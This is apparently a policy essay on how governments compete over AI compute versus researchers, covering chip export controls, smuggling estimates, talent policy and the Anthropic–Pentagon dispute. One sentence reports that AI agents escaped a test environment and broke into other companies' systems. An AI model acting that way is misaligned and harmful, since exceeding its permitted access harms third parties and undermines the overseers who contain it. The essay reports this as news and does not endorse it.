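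A shortage of compute could still stop the process. Whitfill and Wu show that if s is below 1, AI researchers alone can't produce explosive progress unless new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, a condition they consider fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues add that many recent algorithmic improvements work best on very large training runs. In the most extreme case, an improvement brings no benefit until the developer has enough compute to use it. A country with excellent automated researchers but few chips would then accumulate ideas it couldn't use.

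Money could ease the shortage. If better AI earns more, developers can buy more chips and use them to produce still better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which growth became explosive within six years when AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully automated its research, so the result is better evidence of what would follow from full automation than of how likely it is.

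### What happens to the value of researchers

One prediction is that labs with enough chips will use AI to do research that would otherwise require more people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a similar scenario from Anthropic, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If that happens, a government that can't attract researchers could build data centres instead, and China's large supply of graduates would be less of an advantage.

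The other prediction is that the remaining experts will become more valuable, because everything else will wait for them. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people must still do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *n* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*n*)

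If people must do a tenth of the work, AI that does the rest ten times as fast makes the whole process about five times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI can't make it more than ten times as fast. At that point, a researcher who halved the human share would double the laboratory's speed. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also says compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

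Hiring at Anthropic fits this second prediction so far. Business Today reports that the junior share of its technical hiring has dropped from 27 percent to 9 percent. The share of interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. One company's hiring is weak evidence, and a company can cut junior recruitment for other reasons. But if the pattern spreads, the talent race will narrow to fewer, more senior people, and a country's total number of engineering graduates will be an even poorer guide to its chances of building the best models. These figures have little bearing on Ding's average engineers, who do the different work of helping ordinary businesses adopt AI.

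Both predictions could come true, one after the other. As long as some important tasks need people, more chips make the people who can do them more valuable. Once AI can do those tasks too, extra chips replace the experts. Specialists disagree about whether that point is near. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some participants saw AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it might lead to extreme risks. The report describes automated research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

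Even if AI could replace researchers, a state with data centres would still need a good enough model. It would have to rent one from a company that could refuse, build its own, or use a freely available model that might be months behind. The first country to build an AI that can replace elite researchers will probably need elite researchers to do it, while countries that follow may mostly need chips and permission to use that AI.

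Governments have to commit before they know which prediction is right. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A data centre that a government approves in late 2026 could be running by then, but a student who starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 will not finish until 2031.

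## Why governments find resources easier to compete for

Governments have practical reasons to favour chips over researchers. Chips are easier for officials to find, count and keep from a rival. A leader who pays for a data centre can also often open it before leaving office, while spending on researchers is less likely to show results in that time.

### What officials can see, withhold and count

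Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than other inputs to AI because governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because few companies supply it. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper is about regulation, but a government needs much the same powers to hold back a rival as to regulate its own companies.

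A large AI data centre is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the building needs permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, so an official could keep a fairly complete list. Satellite images can still miss chips underground or inside another industrial building, and they don't show what the chips are doing.

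Chips are also easy to withhold, because whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access. Published algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Chips of the same model perform alike, so a law can set a numerical limit on them. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to a conversion relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No government could write a similar rule about researchers, because research skill has no accepted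 unit. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers.

A limit on chips can be easy to write into law even when the chips are hard to detect. 750 H100s would need only about 1 megawatt, based on the power use per chip that Sastry and colleagues give, so the building housing them would not stand out. To enforce the limit, regulators have to rely on chip sellers and data centre owners to check who their customers are.

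Sastry and colleagues rated people, data and algorithms on the same four properties.

| Input | Ease of detecting | Ease of withholding | Ease of counting | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. People score lowest on counting, but they are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and governments can influence where they work, for instance by granting or refusing visas. Part of the difference between people and chips is legal. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state can do with people. A state that ignored those freedoms could keep its researchers from rivals more easily, but it still couldn't measure their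 skill.

Data centres are easy to find, which is a disadvantage in wartime. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's March 2026 attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates to show that data centres have become military targets. A state can move its researchers out of danger much faster than it can move a data centre.

### Elections and delays

Micah Musser led the CSET survey in which about half of AI researchers said they would spend extra money on hiring first. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, he suggested that governments might not do the same because officials can buy chips, or stop others from buying them, fairly directly, while measures to increase talent can be "politically charged or slow to bear fruit".

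Musser made this point in passing and offered no evidence for it, but it is plausible. The two obstacles he named mostly affect different policies. Education is slow, while immigration is politically contested but can be quick. Musser recommended higher caps on skilled immigrants as a short-term measure. A government willing to face the political opposition could therefore bring in researchers within one term of office, so slowness alone can't explain why governments neglect talent.

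Data centres fit the electoral calendar better than doctoral training does. By the Carnegie estimate, a 100-megawatt site in the United States takes about two years to start running, which is half a presidential term. A president who approves one early can see it open before the next election, while one who funds new doctoral places will probably have left office before the students graduate. Clancy and Naugle report growing local resentment of data centres and of the electricity and water projects that serve them, which may be reducing this advantage.

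Clancy and Naugle also built a model of how a country's AI capacity grows, in the form of a diagram of causes and effects without numbers. As AI use grows, the country runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The government notices and invests, and the new supply arrives after a delay. If it arrives too late, growth stalls. The delays differ between inputs, so a country can have plenty of chips and still lack the electricity to run them. Skilled workers take time to train and cost a lot, although a country can also recruit them from abroad.

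The model is preliminary, and Clancy and Naugle don't estimate how long any of the delays last. But it suggests that if a government waits for a shortage before acting, it will do worst with the inputs that take longest to produce. To have enough researchers, it would have to pay for them years before anyone noticed a shortage, and such spending is hard to defend in a budget debate.

Some measures of a country's AI power leave out skilled workers. Clancy and Naugle's model treats these workers as necessary, yet it assumes that a country's AI power depends on its total compute, and they propose to measure that power by compute and the number of leading models. Rhodium's index of the AI supply chain also leaves people out. An official who relies on such measures can show that a new data centre improved the country's position, but has no comparable figure for a new research group.

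The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that wars forced European states to get better at raising money and commanding people. Wang (2025) argues in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* that competition over sovereign AI, which a country can develop with its own infrastructure, data and workers, now has a similar effect. States that feel threatened by rivals expand their capacity to raise resources, compel cooperation, provide services and gather information.

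If Wang is right, chips and power stations suit states' existing strengths, because a government can raise the money and order the construction. But he also includes AI education among the services states need to provide. The four countries he studied (the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore) had all expanded their capacities, so the comparison can't show what states do when they feel no rivalry, and it doesn't test whether rivalry makes them favour resources over people.

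### What companies gain

AI companies have their own reasons to want governments to compete over resources. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an AI arms race with China brings American companies government support and protects them from regulation, because they can describe any new rule as a threat to the national interest. It says the industry used this argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

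Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, funded a website that said a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The finished Action Plan called for faster approval of infrastructure projects and fewer regulations.

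This is good evidence that companies cite the race when they ask for what they want. It is weaker evidence that governments act because companies ask, since an administration that already disliked regulation might have written much the same plan. It also does little to explain how governments choose between chips and researchers. Fear of China could equally justify more visas, and only OpenAI's requests for data centres and training data, among the examples above, directly concern resources.

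The companies say the danger is real. OpenAI told the administration that its policies could help democratic AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. These statements explain what the companies want, but they don't rule out self-interest, because a company can profit from a threat it believes in.

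AI companies disagree about how tightly governments should control chip exports. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Nvidia, which would like to sell to those developers, calls the controls "misguided". AI Now accepts that the controls have hurt Nvidia and Oracle. Yet Anthropic and Nvidia both encourage governments to think of AI in terms of compute. Nvidia sells the chips that governments need to pursue "sovereign AI", a phrase that AI Now says Nvidia coined.

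Some of the pressure for chip controls came from outside the chip industry. According to Transformer, part of the Biden administration's thinking came from CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. It had ties to AI companies too, having given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic.

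### Whether chip controls work

Governments may overestimate how well they can control chips. The main test has been the American effort, since October 2022, to keep the most advanced chips out of China.

Officials can count chips at the factory but lose track of them more easily after a resale. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $510 million worth of servers to China. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In another case, the Singaporean company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it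 had identified "substantially" all of the chips and that Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Estimates of the total depend heavily on the method. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only shipments it could document. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI added up allegations, then adjusted for false reports and undiscovered cases. The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

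| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, documented shipments | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million worth |
| CNAS, extrapolation | 2024 only | About 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Epoch AI, allegations | To end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, adjusted total | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
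| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of hardware |

Tom's Hardware converts the 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, but SemiAnalysis hasn't disclosed how it reached its figure. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for the rest of each server, the number would be nearer 1.2 million H100s. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the problem. The top of even Epoch's adjusted range is more than five times the bottom, so smuggling may make compute harder to count than the "high" rating suggests.

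Chinese companies have also been able to use restricted chips without smuggling them. Before November 2026, they could generally rent such chips abroad, as long as neither the owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it" (*How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logically inconsistent to restrict the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

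Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The total is uncertain, and ChinaTalk puts it between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

An American rule tries to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, and requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it is too early to know how well it works. Carnegie had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Chinese buyers may also be able to get chips through American companies they own. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced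 chips* found that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners.

Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that domestic makers held 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from roughly 95 percent in 2022. Market share doesn't show how many chips China can make, because domestic makers would gain share if Nvidia sold less. Beijing was also financing a chip industry years before the controls began. But Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

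The controls may also have encouraged more efficient training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the methods Chinese developers have published, though American developers can use them too.

Critics conclude that the controls do more harm than good. The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on minerals and made international agreement on AI safety harder, while DeepSeek and Huawei continued to advance. The essay doesn't break down the cost. By 2026 chipmakers couldn't meet demand, so Nvidia could probably find other buyers for many of the chips it couldn't sell in China. The damage to cooperation on safety may be more serious, but it is hard to estimate in dollars.

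Defenders of the controls reply that China still has much less compute than the United States. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5 percent as much as the United States. Epoch's October figures imply nearly 14 percent. King thought renting could add more than 60 percent to China's compute, which would raise the two estimates to about 8 and 22 percent. The gap is partly due to Chinese companies spending less on data centres, though they might spend more if they could buy better chips.

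The Korea Times reports that training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering than training on Nvidia chips. Denying China some of the Nvidia chips it wants therefore also uses up its engineers' time, which chip counts don't measure.

A rough calculation shows what the gaps in the controls are worth. Suppose the United States closed all of them and China lost half its compute. If China's largest training runs shrank in proportion, the extra delay would be:

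extra delay in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth in the largest training runs)

With growth of four- to fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five or six months. Whether the delay justifies the costs depends on whether a lead of a few months can be decisive.

The Cairo Review essay concedes that the controls will make it harder for Chinese companies to get compute for now, but expects this to ease as China makes more chips. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the effect will last and whether it is worth the drawbacks. On present evidence, American officials can slow China's access to compute but not determine how much it gets.

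### What would count against this explanation

Officials rarely say that they favour resources because resources are easier to control. That explanation is an inference from what governments do and what they stand to gain. Officials may instead believe that compute matters more, and some evidence supports them. Budgets can also mislead about a government's priorities, because data centres cost far more than salaries, and a government may leave recruitment to companies that can pay researchers better.

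Records of how officials made their decisions would be the best evidence of why governments favor chips. If officials compared what the same money would achieve spent on chips or on people, and chose chips on the merits, ease of control would not be needed to explain the choice. If governments put as much money and political effort into researchers as into chips, that would be evidence that they don't favor chips.

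Comparing countries could test whether politics explains why governments favour resources over talent. If short terms of office push leaders towards data centres, governments that don't face competitive elections should invest more patiently in education. If hostility to immigration discourages governments from recruiting researchers abroad, countries where skilled immigration is uncontroversial should recruit more of them. The political explanations would look weaker if those governments favoured chips just as strongly.

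## Why states struggle to hold and direct talent

A government competing for researchers can train them, attract them from abroad, keep the ones it has, or deny them to rivals. Success at one often makes another harder.

Universities that admit foreign students will train some who later go home and work for a rival, as some of DeepSeek's staff did. But if universities turn those students away, the rival keeps them from the start. China now restricts some AI staff from leaving the country, which gives Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return. The surest way to keep a researcher from working for a rival is to hire them, but security officials may see the same person as a likely source of leaks.

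The United States handles these conflicts mostly by opening routes that any qualified person can use, such as Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work for a time after finishing a degree. China instead selects individuals through its Thousand Talents Program and later schemes, which recruit hundreds of top researchers a year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The American method works only if researchers want to come, so high visa fees can do it a lot of harm. The Chinese method depends on officials choosing the right people, and on those people trusting that they can leave if the job disappoints them.

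### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that lets them down by leaving ("exit") or by staying and objecting ("voice"). Researchers, unlike chips, can respond to a government in either way.

Exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) affect each other. If leaving is easy, the people most likely to object may go before they have changed anything. But an employer has more reason to listen to someone who might resign. A government that bars researchers from leaving the country removes that leverage without resolving their discontent. It also loses departures as a warning that something is wrong.

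Researchers can also leave an employer without leaving the country. An engineer who quits Google over a military contract may join another Californian company. The number of researchers living in a country therefore overstates how many its government can call on.

### Openness and leaks

Foreign researchers bring ability and some risk that what they learn will reach a rival. A government that restricts them to protect its secrets may end up with fewer secrets worth protecting. A restriction pays only if:

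*p* × *L* > *d* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the restriction prevents a leak, *L* is the damage the leak would do, *d* is the number of researchers the restriction deters, and *v* is the value of each of them to the country. The table compares two policies using invented figures.

| Policy | *p* | *L* | Expected saving | *d* | *v* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all researchers from a rival country | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million | 20 | $10 million | $200 million |
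| Vet each applicant | 1.5% | $5 billion | $75 million | 5 | $10 million | $50 million |

The ban costs twice as much as it saves. It would be worth the cost only if a leak did more than $10 billion of damage, or if the ban deterred fewer than ten people. Vetting prevents slightly fewer leaks but still saves more than it costs, because it deters far fewer researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends a similar change for Chinese scientists, replacing sweeping security holds with case-by-case vetting. The result for vetting assumes that it catches most of the people a ban would rightly have kept out. If it caught almost none of them, it would also cost more than it saves.

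The test doesn't count what a rival gains from the researchers who stay away. If all 20 went to work for the rival, and each was worth $5 million to it, the ban would cost $300 million instead of $200 million. Using an average value can also mislead. Nineteen researchers worth $1 million each and one worth $181 million have the same total value as 20 worth $10 million each, but nearly all the cost of the ban comes from losing one person, whom officials probably can't identify in advance.

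None of the four quantities is easy to measure:

- The chance of preventing a leak (*p*) is uncertain because a prevented leak leaves no trace. Some secrets would also have got out anyway, through hacking or published papers.
- The damage (*L*) depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. DeepSeek needed only months to follow OpenAI's o1, so stealing the method might not have saved a rival much time.
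- The number deterred (*d*) includes people who never applied for a visa, and they appear in no visa records. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to track the movement of AI researchers every month, which would help count those who leave but not those who never came.
- The value of each researcher (*v*) to the country can't be read off pay, even from offers as large as Meta's.

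Officials probably give more weight to the risk of a leak than to the risk of putting off researchers, because a leak can end an official's career and nobody gets blamed when a researcher decides not to apply. This would push governments to restrict more than the test justifies, although without better figures nobody can show that it has.

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known restriction that went wrong involved Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist. He came to the United States as a student in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he worked on American military rockets. In 1945 the army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers.

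In 1950 the FBI accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, but he lost his security clearance and could no longer do much of his work. When he prepared to go to China, American officials seized his papers and locked him up for about two weeks. For the next five years they confined him to the Los Angeles area. The government never charged him with spying. In 1955 it sent him to China during negotiations over American prisoners there.

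China put Qian in charge of its first missile research institute the following year. In 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it put its first satellite into orbit. But the Soviet Union had also supplied sample missiles and advisers until 1960, so China would probably have built missiles without Qian, though later.

The five-year wait made Qian's knowledge of particular American designs out of date. It had much less effect on his ability to organise a research programme and train engineers, which China needed more. The United States had already lost most of the benefit of his work when it revoked his clearance, and in 1955 it let him go to China, a rival that could use his remaining skills.

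Qian's case is famous because it turned out badly, so it isn't evidence of how often suspicion is a mistake. Suspicion would have been justified for Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project with a British team and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that this saved Soviet scientists a year or two. A stricter rule on foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs, but also several of the physicists who made the bomb possible.

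### Objections to military work

Researchers who stay in the country may still refuse to do what the government wants. In September 2017 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, Fortune (2018) reported. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own, according to The Intercept (2018). The employees also warned that the work would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to an extract from their letter in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

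In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told her staff that the company would not renew its Pentagon contract for drone work. Google's engineers were able to influence the company through their objections because they could easily find other jobs. But the Pentagon didn't lose much. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

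In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to agree to mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the government needs. They also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the armed forces needed Claude and the second that Claude was a danger to them.

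The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, chose the label. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government had previously used the label only against foreign companies.

Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. An open letter urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the letter had nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who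 led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

The courts have disagreed about the label, which the Pentagon applied under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government under one law, finding that it had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it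 has overturned several rulings of this kind since 2018.

Unlike most military supplies, Claude has restrictions built into it by its developer, Anthropic, so the developers' objections stay in the product after delivery. The Washington judges relied on this difference. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that these made no legal difference.

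The Pentagon punished Anthropic but did not get Claude without restrictions. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that such punishments could leave the government without access to advanced AI, and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The department could turn to other suppliers, though, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all accepted similar terms. A refusal limits a government most when nobody else can supply what it wants.

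Google's staff had much less influence in 2026 than in 2018. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the company's classified Pentagon contract, and that the total later reached about a thousand. Google told employees that it "proudly" works with the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interprets the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

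A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise. A current researcher said automation was also making protest harder. Both opposed the contract, so they had a reason to blame the company's tactics. Fewer signatures could also mean that fewer employees now object to military work.

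### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

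Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so this was not a staff revolt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast after the break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and they didn't threaten to resign.

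Even so, the statement should worry a government that counts on its researchers to win a race. Its text, which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes competition between companies and countries as an obstacle to slowing down safely. If AI became dangerous enough, some of the people the government most needs might want to slow down just when officials wanted to speed up. But the signatories also asked the government for help, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. A government could gain the researchers' cooperation on this issue by doing what they ask.

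### The armed forces' own shortage

Armed forces also need their own AI specialists to judge what companies sell them and make it work in the field. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, reported that a lack of skilled people was the government's biggest obstacle to buying, building and using AI for national security. It proposed a national academy to train digital specialists for government and a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year.

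In June 2025 the US Army started a smaller scheme for senior people, Detachment 201, which commissioned four executives from technology companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Three more joined in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook AI Research. Each must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). If all seven served the minimum, the army would get 784 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

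The army says the first four helped it build tools for analysing munitions supply chains and plan its use of autonomous systems. Advice from senior people can be valuable even if they work few hours, but the army still needs engineers to carry it out. The army has also opened direct commissions to people with three to five years in technology jobs, and the navy is recruiting software and network specialists for its reserve.

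Tech Force, a Trump administration programme for the whole federal government, set out in 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists. Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that only ten had started work by May 2026. Late that month, the programme's director said it had hired about 200, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Both figures can be correct because new hires may wait some time to start. Hiring wasn't unusually slow by government standards. The previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

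Tech Force mainly recruits people early in their careers, and it doesn't necessarily expect them to stay. Companies help with recruitment and are supposed to assure applicants that government experience will count in their favour later. This makes a government job easier to accept, but agencies may lose recruits soon after they learn how the agencies work.

A related campaign called War Force aimed to attract hundreds of applicants for engineering jobs at the defence department, with applications closing in July 2026. Applicants had to be US citizens who could get a security clearance, according to the government's personnel office, OPM (2026). The rule has an obvious security purpose, but it excludes many of the country's best researchers. Most of the leading conference authors who work in the United States took their first degree elsewhere, and many are probably not citizens. War Force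 sought engineers to adapt existing systems for military units, and such engineers are easier to find among citizens than elite researchers are.

### When states have directed scientists

Researchers can work under orders, and states have sometimes directed them very successfully. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, brought thousands of scientists and engineers together under army control. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, opened in 1943, and the first test followed in July 1945.

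Fear of Germany made much of the Manhattan Project possible. Several of the leading physicists were refugees from fascism who believed that Hitler might get the bomb first, so the government mostly needed to persuade rather than compel them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos after concluding in 1944 that Germany was not going to build a bomb.

The government also controlled the uranium, the factories and the laboratories, so a physicist who wanted to work on a nuclear weapon in the United States had nowhere else to go. Wartime secrecy limited what the scientists could publish and who they could discuss their work with, and most expected these limits to end with the war.

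American officials also accepted a good deal of risk by employing foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien when the United States entered the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to intern Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, but the war secretary refused. Szilard later organised a petition, signed by about 70 colleagues, against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition had no effect because the government by then had the weapon and no longer needed the scientists' consent.

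Force has worked too. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a successful bomber while imprisoned. Their jailers could tell whether the aircraft flew well, so the prisoners could not easily do poor work unnoticed. Officials could similarly check an AI model's test scores, but they would find it harder to tell whether a researcher had withheld her best idea.

Few of these conditions hold for AI. Private companies employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the chips, and researchers disagree about whether a rival state or the technology itself is the greater danger. A military contract for AI gives the developer more lasting influence than Szilard had, because customers depend on the developer for updates and newer models. A major war could change researchers' minds about working for the state. A government could also take control of so much computing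 power that anyone who wanted to build the most advanced AI would have to work for it, much as physicists who wanted to build a bomb had to join the Manhattan Project.

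## How the United States and China set their priorities

The American and Chinese governments both want more chips and electricity, but they treat researchers differently. In 2025 and 2026 the United States tried to make foreign specialists more expensive to hire, mainly to protect American workers. China invited foreign scientists and reportedly stopped some of its own AI staff from travelling without permission.

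### What each government builds

American companies pay for most of the country's data centres, so the government mainly helps by letting them build faster. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which proposed more than 90 federal actions. These included sparing many data centre projects a detailed environmental review, opening federal land to data centres and power plants, and keeping existing power stations from closing early. The administration complained that American electricity capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had expanded its grid quickly.

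The US government subsidises chip factories directly. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for them, and in August 2025 the government converted money it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

The Action Plan's workforce policies mostly concern the trades. It directs agencies to identify the jobs that AI infrastructure depends on, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and to expand apprenticeships in them. It also recommends more research training for students at national laboratories, but it has no recommendation on visas or on recruiting researchers from abroad. That is a large omission, given that about two-thirds of the leading conference authors working in the United States took their first degree in another country. Training electricians mainly serves the race for resources, because they build and wire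 the data centres.

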